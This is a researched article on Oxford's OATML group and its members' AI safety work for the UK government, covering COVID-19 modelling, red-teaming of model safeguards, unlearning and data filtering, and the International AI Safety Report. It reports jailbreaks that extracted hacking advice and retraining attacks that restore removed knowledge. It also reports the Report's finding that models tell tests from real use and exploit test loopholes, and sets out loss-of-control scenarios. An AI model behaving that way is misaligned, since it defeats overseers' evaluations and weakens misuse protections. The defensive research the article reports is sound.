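# Yarin Gal's Oxford machine learning group and its members in UK government AI safety work

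## What is the Oxford group, and how did its members come to advise governments?

Yarin Gal, a professor of machine learning, leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) in the University of Oxford's computer science department. He and several of his doctoral students have done public work on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Gal became the first research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the British government set up in 2023 to evaluate those risks. He now advises its permanent successor, the AI Security Institute, where his student Xander Davies has also worked. Sören Mindermann, who left the group in 2023, was scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, which reviewed research on what such models can do and what harm they might cause. Jan Brauner, who left in 2024, wrote a widely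 noticed paper on extreme AI risks with Mindermann and others.

The British body has had four names. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, "foundation model" being another term for a large general-purpose AI model, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from the trade association techUK. On 7 September 2023, eleven weeks after the team started, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), named Gal as research director. Ministers made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park closed, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver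 Plan for Change* gave the reason as a sharper focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, with bias and freedom of speech left out. The International AI Safety Report also came out of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the countries there agreed to a joint review of the science, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and the Institute took in its secretariat.

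### A machine learning group with many interests

Gal announced the group on his University of Oxford page on 30 October 2018, calling it a general machine learning group. A few of its students had started the year before. The first research field listed on that page is Bayesian deep learning, which tries to measure how uncertain a neural network's answers are. An ordinary trained network has one fixed value for each internal parameter. It gives an answer to any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that answer may look as confident as a good one. The Bayesian approach keeps a range of plausible values for each parameter. Agreement among the answers across that range is grounds for confidence, but a person should probably check the result if they vary widely.

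That is useful in almost any field, and the group has applied its methods widely. OATML's *News* has items on brain tumour scans, a flood detector that the European Space Agency's partners put into orbit, a paper in *Nature* with a Harvard laboratory on which genetic variants cause disease, and a search for signs of life on Mars. The newest publication on OATML's home page, from October 2026, is on forecasting landslides in Nepal. The group also worked on AI safety, but for a long time this was a small part of its work. Tim Rudner, a doctoral student, wrote a series of papers on the subject for non-experts in March 2021, and Brauner gave talks on risks from advanced AI to German scholarship holders in June 2022.

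By October 2025, OATML's *Group Members* page listed thirty former members, twenty of whom had been doctoral students or associates working on a doctorate. The page gives dates but not destinations, so it doesn't show what share went into government. Among those whose careers are easy to trace, Clare Lyle went to Google DeepMind, Rudner joined New York University and later the University of Toronto, and Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that builds language models. Some former members went into government work, but there is no sign that this was the usual path.

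### Working out which COVID-19 measures worked

The COVID-19 pandemic brought Brauner, Mindermann and Gal into contact with governments. In early 2020 most countries tried to slow the virus with nonpharmaceutical interventions, such as limits on gatherings, school and business closures, and stay-at-home orders. Together these measures clearly slowed the virus, but it was largely unknown how much each one contributed, and some were far more burdensome than others.

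Brauner had studied medicine before he turned to machine learning. He, Mindermann and Mrinank Sharma, who was in Oxford's statistics department, led a team of nineteen authors. Their main paper, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, came out in *Science* in December 2020. It compared 41 countries, 34 of them European, between 22 January and 30 May 2020. The method depends on the countries having been poorly coordinated, because no statistical technique could have separated the effects if they had all imposed the same measures on the same day. For any two measures, the data included an average of 504 "country-days" on which one was in force without the other.

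This required accurate dates, but the team found gaps and wrong entries in the public datasets. So two authors researched each country separately, for about an hour and a half each, and checked their entries against other datasets. Contractors then entered all the data again.

The model centres on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. Above 1 the epidemic grows; below 1 it shrinks. Each country starts with its own basic value, R₀, and every measure in force multiplies that value down:

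R = R₀ × exp(−α₁x₁) × exp(−α₂x₂) × …

Here x is 1 on days when a measure is in force and 0 otherwise, and α is the measure's strength. Suppose R is 3.0 and a country brings in two measures, one that cuts R by 40% and one that cuts it by 30%. R falls to 3.0 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.26. The second measure removes 30% of the 1.8 that remains after the first, so it lowers R by 0.54, compared with 0.9 on its own. Adding the two cuts to get 70% would wrongly give an R of 0.9 and a shrinking epidemic. The country still needs a third measure that cuts R by about 21% to bring R below 1.

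R cannot be observed directly, and countries record only confirmed cases and deaths, which lag behind infections. The model assumes an average delay of about 11 days from infection to a confirmed case and about 22 days to a death. It uses cases and deaths to estimate earlier infections, infections to estimate R on each day, and R to estimate the effect of the measures in force.

Statisticians call this a Bayesian hierarchical model. It is hierarchical because it estimates each measure's strength at two levels, an average across all countries and a value for each country that can differ somewhat from that average. The estimate for a country with little data therefore draws partly on data from the others, without having to match them. The model is Bayesian because the unknown quantities, including those delays, start as ranges of plausible values, which the data then narrow, so the results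 are also ranges. Gal's work on neural networks shows the same concern with honest uncertainty, although this model doesn't use one.

Brauner and colleagues estimated these reductions in R:

| Measure | Median reduction | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people or fewer | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people or fewer | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people or fewer | 42% | 17 to 60% |
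| Some high-risk businesses closed (bars, gyms and the like) | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of everything else | 13% | −5 to 31% |
| All measures together | 77% | 67 to 85% |

The intervals are wide, and three of them reach below zero, which would mean that the measure raised transmission. They are wide partly because they were designed to cover how much an effect may differ between countries as well as the uncertainty about its average. The finding that drew attention was the small extra effect of stay-at-home orders. The authors thought that a country with the average R₀ of 3.3 could probably have brought R below 1 without such an order, by closing schools, universities and high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people. The margin is thin, though,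 as multiplying the median estimates gives an R of about 0.97.

### The limits the authors found

The researchers who did this work also produced much of the best criticism of it. These models rest on assumptions that are certainly false in detail, for instance that a measure is as strong in its third week as in its first. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) examined how much the results depended on such assumptions in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, which the group lists among its papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. They built eight models: their own, one that followed the work of Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, and six variants. They tested how well each model predicted the epidemic in six countries whose data had not been used to fit it, and how much its estimates changed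 when they left out one of the measures.

The models that allowed for random day-to-day variation in transmission did better on both tests. Without this feature, a model attributes every fluctuation in the data to the measures it includes, even when something else caused it. The researchers dropped the two models that lacked it, including the Imperial model, and ran the remaining six under more than 600 conditions. The broad pattern held, with school and university closures near the top and stay-at-home orders near the bottom. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same team had built the model and collected the data, and this sort of test cannot catch a mistake that all the variants share.

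They also showed mathematically that if a measure's strength does vary from place to place, the estimate is the average effect it added to the other measures in force, taken over the days and countries in which it applied. The 13% for stay-at-home orders therefore doesn't show what an order would achieve alone, since countries almost always had the other measures in place already. Sharma and colleagues warned against treating the effects as causal. People may have started to keep their distance at about the time a ban came in, and the estimate for the ban would then include the effect of that distancing.

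*Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) covered 17 measures in 114 regions of seven countries during Europe's second wave. Flaxman and three of his co-authors had by then joined the team. All the measures together cut R by 66% (61 to 69%), compared with 77 to 82% in first-wave studies. The effect of closing all schools and universities, one of the strongest measures in the spring of 2020, fell much more, to a 7% reduction in R (4 to 10%).

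The authors attribute the difference to changes in schools. In the first wave, governments closed schools that had almost no precautions. By the autumn, many schools had testing, ventilation and smaller groups, so closing them prevented less transmission. The first closures may also have frightened the public into caution, an effect that later closures would not repeat. A government that had planned its second winter around the 38% figure would have expected far too much from closing schools. Sharma and colleagues found that the second-wave figures predicted the third wave better than the older ones did.

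### From the papers to the officials

In June 2020, half a year before the *Science* paper, OATML announced that Brauner and Mindermann would speak on 12 June to the COVID-19 modelling group of Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency.

The group's best-documented contact with the British government was about masks. In September 2021 OATML reported that Brauner and Mindermann had presented their research on mask-wearing to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government, and advised it on mask policy. The research was published the following year as *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues, 2022), with Gal, Brauner, Mindermann and Sharma among the authors. The study combined case numbers from 92 regions with about 20 million survey responses on mask-wearing. An increase from nobody to everybody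 reporting that they wore a mask most of the time in public was associated with a 25% lower R (uncertainty range 6 to 43%). At the levels of mask-wearing that regions actually reached, the average reduction was 19%.

The rest of the study was less convenient for officials deciding whether to make masks compulsory. When Leech and colleagues modelled legal mandates instead of actual mask-wearing, they found no effect. Most people who took up masks had done so before the law required it, and mandates raised wearing by only 8.6% on average. The researchers did not conclude that mandates were useless, and the second-wave study estimated a 12% benefit from a strict rule covering most or all shared public spaces. The group's notice does not cover what Brauner and Mindermann recommended to the Cabinet Office or whether it changed any policy.

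The evidence for other contacts is weaker. Brauner's profile on the group's website, OATML's *Jan Brauner*, mentions advice or presentations to SAGE, the scientific committee that advises the British government in emergencies, and to a science forum of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The profile is the group's own description of its member, and it gives no date or subject for SAGE. In July 2022, Gal, Brauner, Mindermann and Sharma won an Oxford University award for the social impact of the COVID-19 work.

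The group counted Sharma as a member in its notice of that award, but he belonged to the statistics department and is not on the group's list of former members. He also went on to work in AI safety, but at a company. He led safeguards research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, until he resigned in February 2026 (Hawley, 2026, *A 'World in Peril'*).

The mask advice does not appear to have led to Gal's appointment to the Taskforce. When the UK government announced the appointment in 2023, it cited his standing in machine learning and did not mention COVID-19. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team, but in the first year of the pandemic, before the mask advice.

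## What did Yarin Gal and Xander Davies do at the Taskforce and the AI Security Institute?

Gal became research director of the Taskforce in September 2023 and kept his post at Oxford. At the time, the British government had very few people who had worked on frontier AI. In June, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join the technology department, was the only one among its roughly 1,500 civil servants. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Taskforce, gave these figures in the government report that announced Gal's appointment.

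Hogarth measured the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience with frontier AI. The total was three years in June 2023, more than 50 in September and, according to the UK government's next report on the Taskforce, 150 by the end of October. This measure is flattering because a few senior people can raise it a lot, and headcounts are easier to judge. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and there were more than 30 by May, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

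From February 2024 Gal was one of three research directors. The others were Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who led the work on AI's effects on society. Irving started in April and at first worked mainly on safety cases, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In his account of his time in government, Gal mentions safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

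It isn't clear when Gal stopped being a research director. The Institute's staff page *Yarin Gal* still gave him that title in early May 2026. By July, his University of Oxford page described him as an expert advisor to the Institute, and by November the Institute's *Careers* page called him a former research director. These pages suggest that he changed roles between May and July 2026, but staff pages go out of date, so he may have changed roles earlier. The Institute was already advertising for a research director to lead safeguards or one of two other teams in August 2025, in a notice published by Tech Nation as *Research Director*.

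### Testing safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter what goes in and comes out, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. How dangerous a model is in practice depends on these measures as well as on what the model knows. For example, a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon is much less dangerous if nobody can get it to do so.

The Institute therefore tests safeguards separately from abilities. Its staff act as attackers, a practice known as red-teaming. They ask for things the model should refuse, try to get round the refusal, and record what worked and how much effort it took. They then tell the company, which tries to fix the weakness. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Davies told The New York Times for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

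In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, worked on the public models it had tested. Two years later, according to The New York Times, the Institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Safeguards may have improved, since six hours of work by specialists is a higher barrier than a basic jailbreak, but the tests and the models were different.

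The effort needed to evade safeguards matters because no safeguard is likely to stop everyone. Davies helped to write *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, listed on OATML's *Xander Davies* page, which shows how a developer could use a measurement of this effort. A hypothetical developer first has a red team estimate the effort, then puts that estimate into a mathematical model of how far it would deter misuse. The developer uses the model to keep estimating risk while the system is in use, and can respond if a new attack makes evasion easier.

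A company could do all of this itself, and the large ones do some of it. Hogarth argued that without a government team, companies would be marking their own homework. The Institute also works with Britain's national security agencies. But according to The New York Times, it keeps much of its work private, its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, and it has no regulatory power. It therefore can't make a company repair a safeguard, even after showing that the safeguard fails.

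### Who founded the safeguards team?

Gal and Davies are each credited with founding the Safeguards team. Gal writes on his University of Oxford page that he founded it while at the Taskforce. According to Davies's biography on the website of Gal's own group, OATML, Davies was on the founding team of the Institute, where he "founded and led the adversarial ML team (Safeguards Analysis)". Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make AI systems fail and how to prevent such failures.

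These two accounts probably describe the same work. Gal, as a director, may have decided to create the team and found people for it, while Davies built and ran it. This is a guess, because neither account mentions the other man's part. Hogarth was still advertising for someone to lead "Safeguards Analysis" in February 2024, which suggests that the team took some months to form.

Davies's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as safeguards team lead and head of the Institute's red-teaming group. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute named Davies and Eric Winsor as leaders of the team that tests safeguards against misuse, with Gal and Irving as its advisers. Davies and Winsor still led the team in September, according to the job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which did not mention any advisers. The team sends its findings to companies including Anthropic,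 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to British officials and to other governments.

Davies studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded a student AI safety team, and then joined the Institute. He became Gal's student only afterwards, in 2024, when he began a doctorate supervised by Gal and Sadie Creese, an Oxford professor of cybersecurity.

### Bringing in academics

The Institute also tried to get university researchers to work on its problems. Its Academic Engagement Programme consisted of joint research and a series of workshops, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Academic Engagement*. The joint projects usually lasted four to six months, and their results were made public. Applicants sent a 500-word proposal, and the Institute could sometimes offer money or computing power. Early partners included Sergey Levine at Berkeley, on reducing deception by AI models, and Zico Kolter at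 Carnegie Mellon, on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The Institute published the workshops' conclusions as "problem books", lists of research questions that participants thought important.

The Institute does not name the programme's founder, but Gal took part in it. He hosted a session for the Institute on the security of frontier models, according to the AI Security Forum's *Workshops*. The first problem book came out of workshops at the forum's 2024 event. It covered weaknesses in AI software, the risks of building models into other products, and malicious use of open and closed models.

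Another early project, with Oxford, was a survey of "unlearning" for AI safety. This is very probably *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which has nineteen authors, including Gal and Mindermann. Fazl Barez of Oxford led the project and wrote most of the text. Gal and Mindermann gave feedback and advice.

### Why it is hard to make a model forget

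Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some particular knowledge and keeps the rest. The simplest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss:

L = −E[log M(y | x)]

Here M(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, the text that follows x, and E is the average over the training examples. A low loss means the model predicts the text well. The backwards method, called gradient ascent, raises the loss on the text that the model should forget, but it tends to damage unrelated knowledge too. Another method, representation misdirection, changes the model so that text on the forbidden topic produces something like random noise inside it.

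Barez and colleagues doubted that any such method could control what a model can do. Their best-supported objection is that the supposedly forgotten knowledge comes back. Several research groups had restored it with a little further training, known as fine-tuning, sometimes even on text unrelated to the topic. The methods seem mostly to hide knowledge and leave the underlying mechanisms intact.

A deeper difficulty is that a model can have a dangerous ability without knowing any dangerous facts. A model that has forgotten how to exploit a software flaw might work it out again from ordinary programming knowledge, which no developer wants to remove. Forgetting can also do harm, since a model that knows nothing about security flaws may write code full of them. The paper's examples of these problems are mostly hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments on relearning. The paper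 concludes that unlearning suits the removal of specific data, such as someone's personal details, and can be only one part of a wider approach to safety.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The relearning problem is worst for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Filters and account monitoring don't help once someone has the model on their own computer, where they can also train away its refusals. One possible solution is to never teach the model the dangerous material. Oxford, the Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and releases language models, tested this together.

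The results are in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Gal's college, Christ Church, described him as the paper's senior author (*OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY*, 2025), but others did most of the work. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the idea, Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper led the attacks on the finished models. Gal was one of three advisers, and Davies was one of five people who gave technical, logistical and writing support.

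The team worked with "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that someone would need before attempting a biological weapon but that is not itself dangerous. They filtered the training text in two stages. They first searched each document for about 6,000 specialist terms and passed those with fewer than two, about 90% of the total. A small language model, trained to recognise the relevant kind of biology, could then examine the rest and pass the harmless ones. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, filtering more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

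The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on up to 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were identical except for the choice of data and the defences added to some of them. This is the study's main strength, because a difference between the filtered and unfiltered models must come from the filtering. Few university groups can afford such an experiment. In the best version, the researchers filtered the first 500 billion tokens with the search for terms alone and used the second stage only for the last 50 billion.

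To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of about 1,200 questions. The test is seriously flawed because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score about 25%. So the team dropped every question that three other models could all answer without seeing the question, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. The filtered models scored close to chance, with little or no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

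The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it turns to a forbidden topic. The two defences did about equally well until someone tampered with the model:

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Close to chance | Close to chance |
| After further training on harmless text | No change | Defence soon fails |
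| After further training on the biology papers | Knowledge grows, but stays below the unfiltered model's | Knowledge soon returns to the unfiltered model's level |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model | Mostly fails to use it |
| Answer supplied after further training | Defence fails | Defence fails |

The retraining attack used about 300 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps, and the researchers put their method's advantage at more than tenfold. In Christ Church's announcement, Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because retraining did improve the filtered models. EleutherAI describes the method as tamper-resistant rather than robust because it expects that enough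 good data would defeat it.

O'Brien and colleagues were franker in the paper, where they acknowledged that the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors and that someone able to run a hundred steps of training can usually run thousands. They hoped that data would be the main obstacle, since WMDP's collection of papers and questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. But that collection is now public, and nobody knows how hard it would be to assemble an equivalent set of truly dangerous material.

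Filtering fails when the answer is in the prompt, which may matter more as models increasingly search the web themselves. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstract, a filtered model did little better than guessing, but with it the model did almost as well as an unfiltered one. The team pointed out that a person who can find such a document could also read it without the model's help. That is fair for a single abstract, although a capable model could still help someone understand and combine many documents. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model fixed this weakness, but not when the attacker also retrained the model.

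Filtering also does not seem to prevent some harms. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They tested filtering on only one subject, using small models that were well behind the best open models of their size.

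### Later tests of filtering

Research in 2026 has supported the basic idea but made the size of the benefit less certain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering with unlearning by a form of representation misdirection, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, knowledge filtered out by removing whole documents, as O'Brien's team had done, took only 1.5 times as much retraining to restore as unlearned knowledge. Removing individual tokens raised this to 13 times. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. However, larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to learn what filtering had kept from them, which is a bad sign for using filtering to protect frontier models.

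Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two approaches by filtering medical text out of the training data and applying gradient ascent at intervals during training. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien's team had tried to strengthen their own filtering by adding false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit.

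Some developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody had measured how well this protection survives retraining in such models, and set out to do so for models of proteins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites O'Brien's team but still lists as an open problem which kinds of abilities filtering can remove.

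## What was Sören Mindermann's part in the International AI Safety Report?

Mindermann was scientific lead of the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, for which he is best known. He worked from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio supervised him. Britain commissioned the report, but unlike Gal and Davies, Mindermann did not work inside the British government. He later helped plan the second edition, but other people led the writing.

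The Report's strong British ties make this easy to get wrong. The UK government owns the copyright, and the AI Security Institute employs most of the secretariat, which organises the work. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed nine secretariat members from the Institute and five from Mila.

### How the Report is made

More than 30 people wrote the second edition of the Report, which covers general-purpose AI, or systems that can do many different tasks. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to an international advisory panel, a group of senior researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and reviewers from civil society and companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could therefore comment on a text that assesses their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

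Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The members gave only technical feedback, and the writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content. By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. A government cannot weaken a finding it dislikes in the AI report, but it also has less reason to feel bound by that finding.

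SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025), a short biography for a conference in Singapore, describes the first edition as "supported by 33 nations and intergovernmental organisations", meaning 30 countries and three organisations. Supporting the report did not mean agreeing with every finding, and the second edition has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

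### Mindermann's roles

Mindermann was a doctoral student in Oxford from 2019 to 2023. Gal supervised him together with Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his interests already included the economic and political side of machine learning, according to OATML's *Sören Mindermann*. He then went to Mila as a postdoctoral researcher. His part in the Report changed from one edition to the next:

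| Date | Stage of the Report | Mindermann's role |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Scientific lead |
| January 2025 | First full edition | Scientific lead |
| February to July 2025 | Planning of the second edition | Scientific Adviser to the Chair |
| From July 2025 | Writing of the second edition | Consultant |
| November 2025 | Update on safeguards and risk management | Member of the writing group, labelled "Interim Lead 2026" |

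*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the last label, which is misleading on its own because Mindermann did not lead the Report in 2026. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first edition, has the same label and also advised Bengio during the planning phase. He and Mindermann probably ran the preparations for the 2026 edition until its lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, took over.

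About 100 experts contributed to the first edition. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the writers, had also worked with Mindermann on the COVID-19 study in *Science*. As a scientific lead, Mindermann presumably had a large say in which evidence was included and how the text described it. But the Report lists contributors' titles without recording who wrote which passage, so his share can't be identified.

Mindermann has since moved to the University of Cambridge. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote on getting language models to describe behaviour they have learned, gives his affiliation in April 2026 as Cambridge's Ashwood Centre on AI Science and Policy. Mila's page *Sören Mindermann* now lists him as a former member. An undated page of the same title from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls him a research affiliate there, but it is probably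 old because it also describes his work on the first Report as current.

In July 2026 Mindermann was one of three lead writers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which is meant to complement the Report by setting out what researchers should study next. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. He has also kept working with Gal. The two co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute and others on unsolved problems in managing open-weight models.

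### What the first edition concluded

The January 2025 edition sorted risks into three groups. Malicious use covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Malfunctions are cases in which a system itself goes wrong. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, such as many people losing their jobs at once. The second edition kept the three groups but changed what was in them:

| Group | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
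|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons | Much the same, with more on crime |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global gap in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The evidence for these risks was very uneven. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article on how governments should use research, drew on the Report to separate them into two groups. Scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable answers, bias and breaches of privacy were already causing harm. There was only partial evidence for large effects on jobs, hacking or biological attacks with AI's help, and loss of control, and experts made very different predictions about these.

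The clearest case is loss of control, the first edition's term for future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In some of these scenarios, called "active", a system works to undermine the people in charge of it. In "passive" scenarios, people hand over important decisions and stop checking them, perhaps because the system is too fast or complicated to follow, or because they trust it too much.

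The contributors broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not cause such a loss of control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought active loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest chance but considered the possible harm severe enough to deserve attention. The International AI Safety Report presented this range of opinion without choosing a side. That treats the disagreement honestly, but it gives a minister little idea of how much to spend on the problem.

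The first edition called the minister's difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve a great deal within months, while good evidence about its harms takes longer to collect. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary and are hard to remove. If it waits for firm evidence, the harm may come first. Better research helps, but a government may have to decide before it is finished.

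One partial solution is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger what action. Many companies now have such policies, often called "if-then" commitments. If a test shows that a model has some dangerous ability, the company must add particular protections before releasing it. This delays strict measures until there is some sign that they are needed.

Companies have also acted on evidence that was only suggestive. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Acting early seems reasonable given how bad an attack could be, but the same reasoning could justify restricting almost any capable model if the tests are never good enough to rule the danger out.

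The article on evidence-based policy suggested instead treating disagreement among experts as a reason to produce evidence faster. Producing evidence has become harder in one respect. Bengio and colleagues report in the second edition that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A good result may therefore show only that the model behaves well when tested.

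### The Report's findings and Mindermann's opinions

None of this can be read as Mindermann's personal view, because the disclaimer in the second edition applies to individual writers and even to Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the text. The Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but Mindermann has made some elsewhere, notably in the paper on extreme AI risks that he wrote with Brauner, Bengio and others.

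Joint papers are also an imperfect guide to his opinions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information at AI companies. It lists him as one of 48 authors and includes a note that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

### What the second edition changed

The February 2026 edition narrows its focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio explained in the foreword that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

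It also has more on the future, including several possible paths to 2030 based on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Progress might slow (for instance, for lack of data or energy), continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

According to the International AI Safety Report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, although in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

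In prompt injection, an attacker gives a model input designed to get around its safeguards. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that the success rate of these attacks had been falling, but that skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

### Criticisms and replies

The Report's most obvious weakness is that it goes out of date quickly. Models have far exceeded the half-hour figure since February. By July 2026, the Singapore document, which Mindermann co-wrote, was reporting that new models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The Report's team has accepted that a yearly publication cannot keep pace, and in October 2025 it began publishing shorter updates between editions. The updates keep the facts more current, but government decisions based on an edition may still take years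 to change.

Readers might also complain that the Report gives too much weight to catastrophic risks, since Bengio has often warned in public about extreme ones. The choice of contributors partly answers this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, both worked on the second edition, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. Someone therefore probably raised the sceptical case, but the writers were free to reject advice, so the final balance could still be wrong.

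The narrower scope can also be criticised for leaving out too much. The second edition dropped bias and breaches of privacy as separate subjects, although they were among the harms with the firmest evidence in the first. The AI Security Institute had already dropped bias, so a reader might suspect that the government, which pays for much of the secretariat, had influenced the Report. There is no direct evidence of this, and Bengio attributed the change to extensive consultation. Still, the narrower scope makes the second edition a poor guide to the total harm that AI does, even if it is a better guide to the newest dangers.

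The United States declined to back the second edition, TIME reported on 3 February 2026. It had a representative on the first edition's advisory panel but is not listed on the second's. This weakens the case that the Report represents an international consensus, since most of the leading AI companies are American. The effect on the Report's expertise was probably smaller, because researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT were among the writers, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the draft.

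## What do Brauner, Mindermann and Gal say about the risks of AI?

Brauner and Mindermann have argued that people could lose control of advanced AI, that this could end in human extinction, and that governments should regulate the most powerful systems strictly. They set out the case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper with 25 authors. Gal, who was not one of them, has said little in public about how dangerous AI might become. His clearest statement is about the misuse of open-weight models.

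### Brauner's career since 2023

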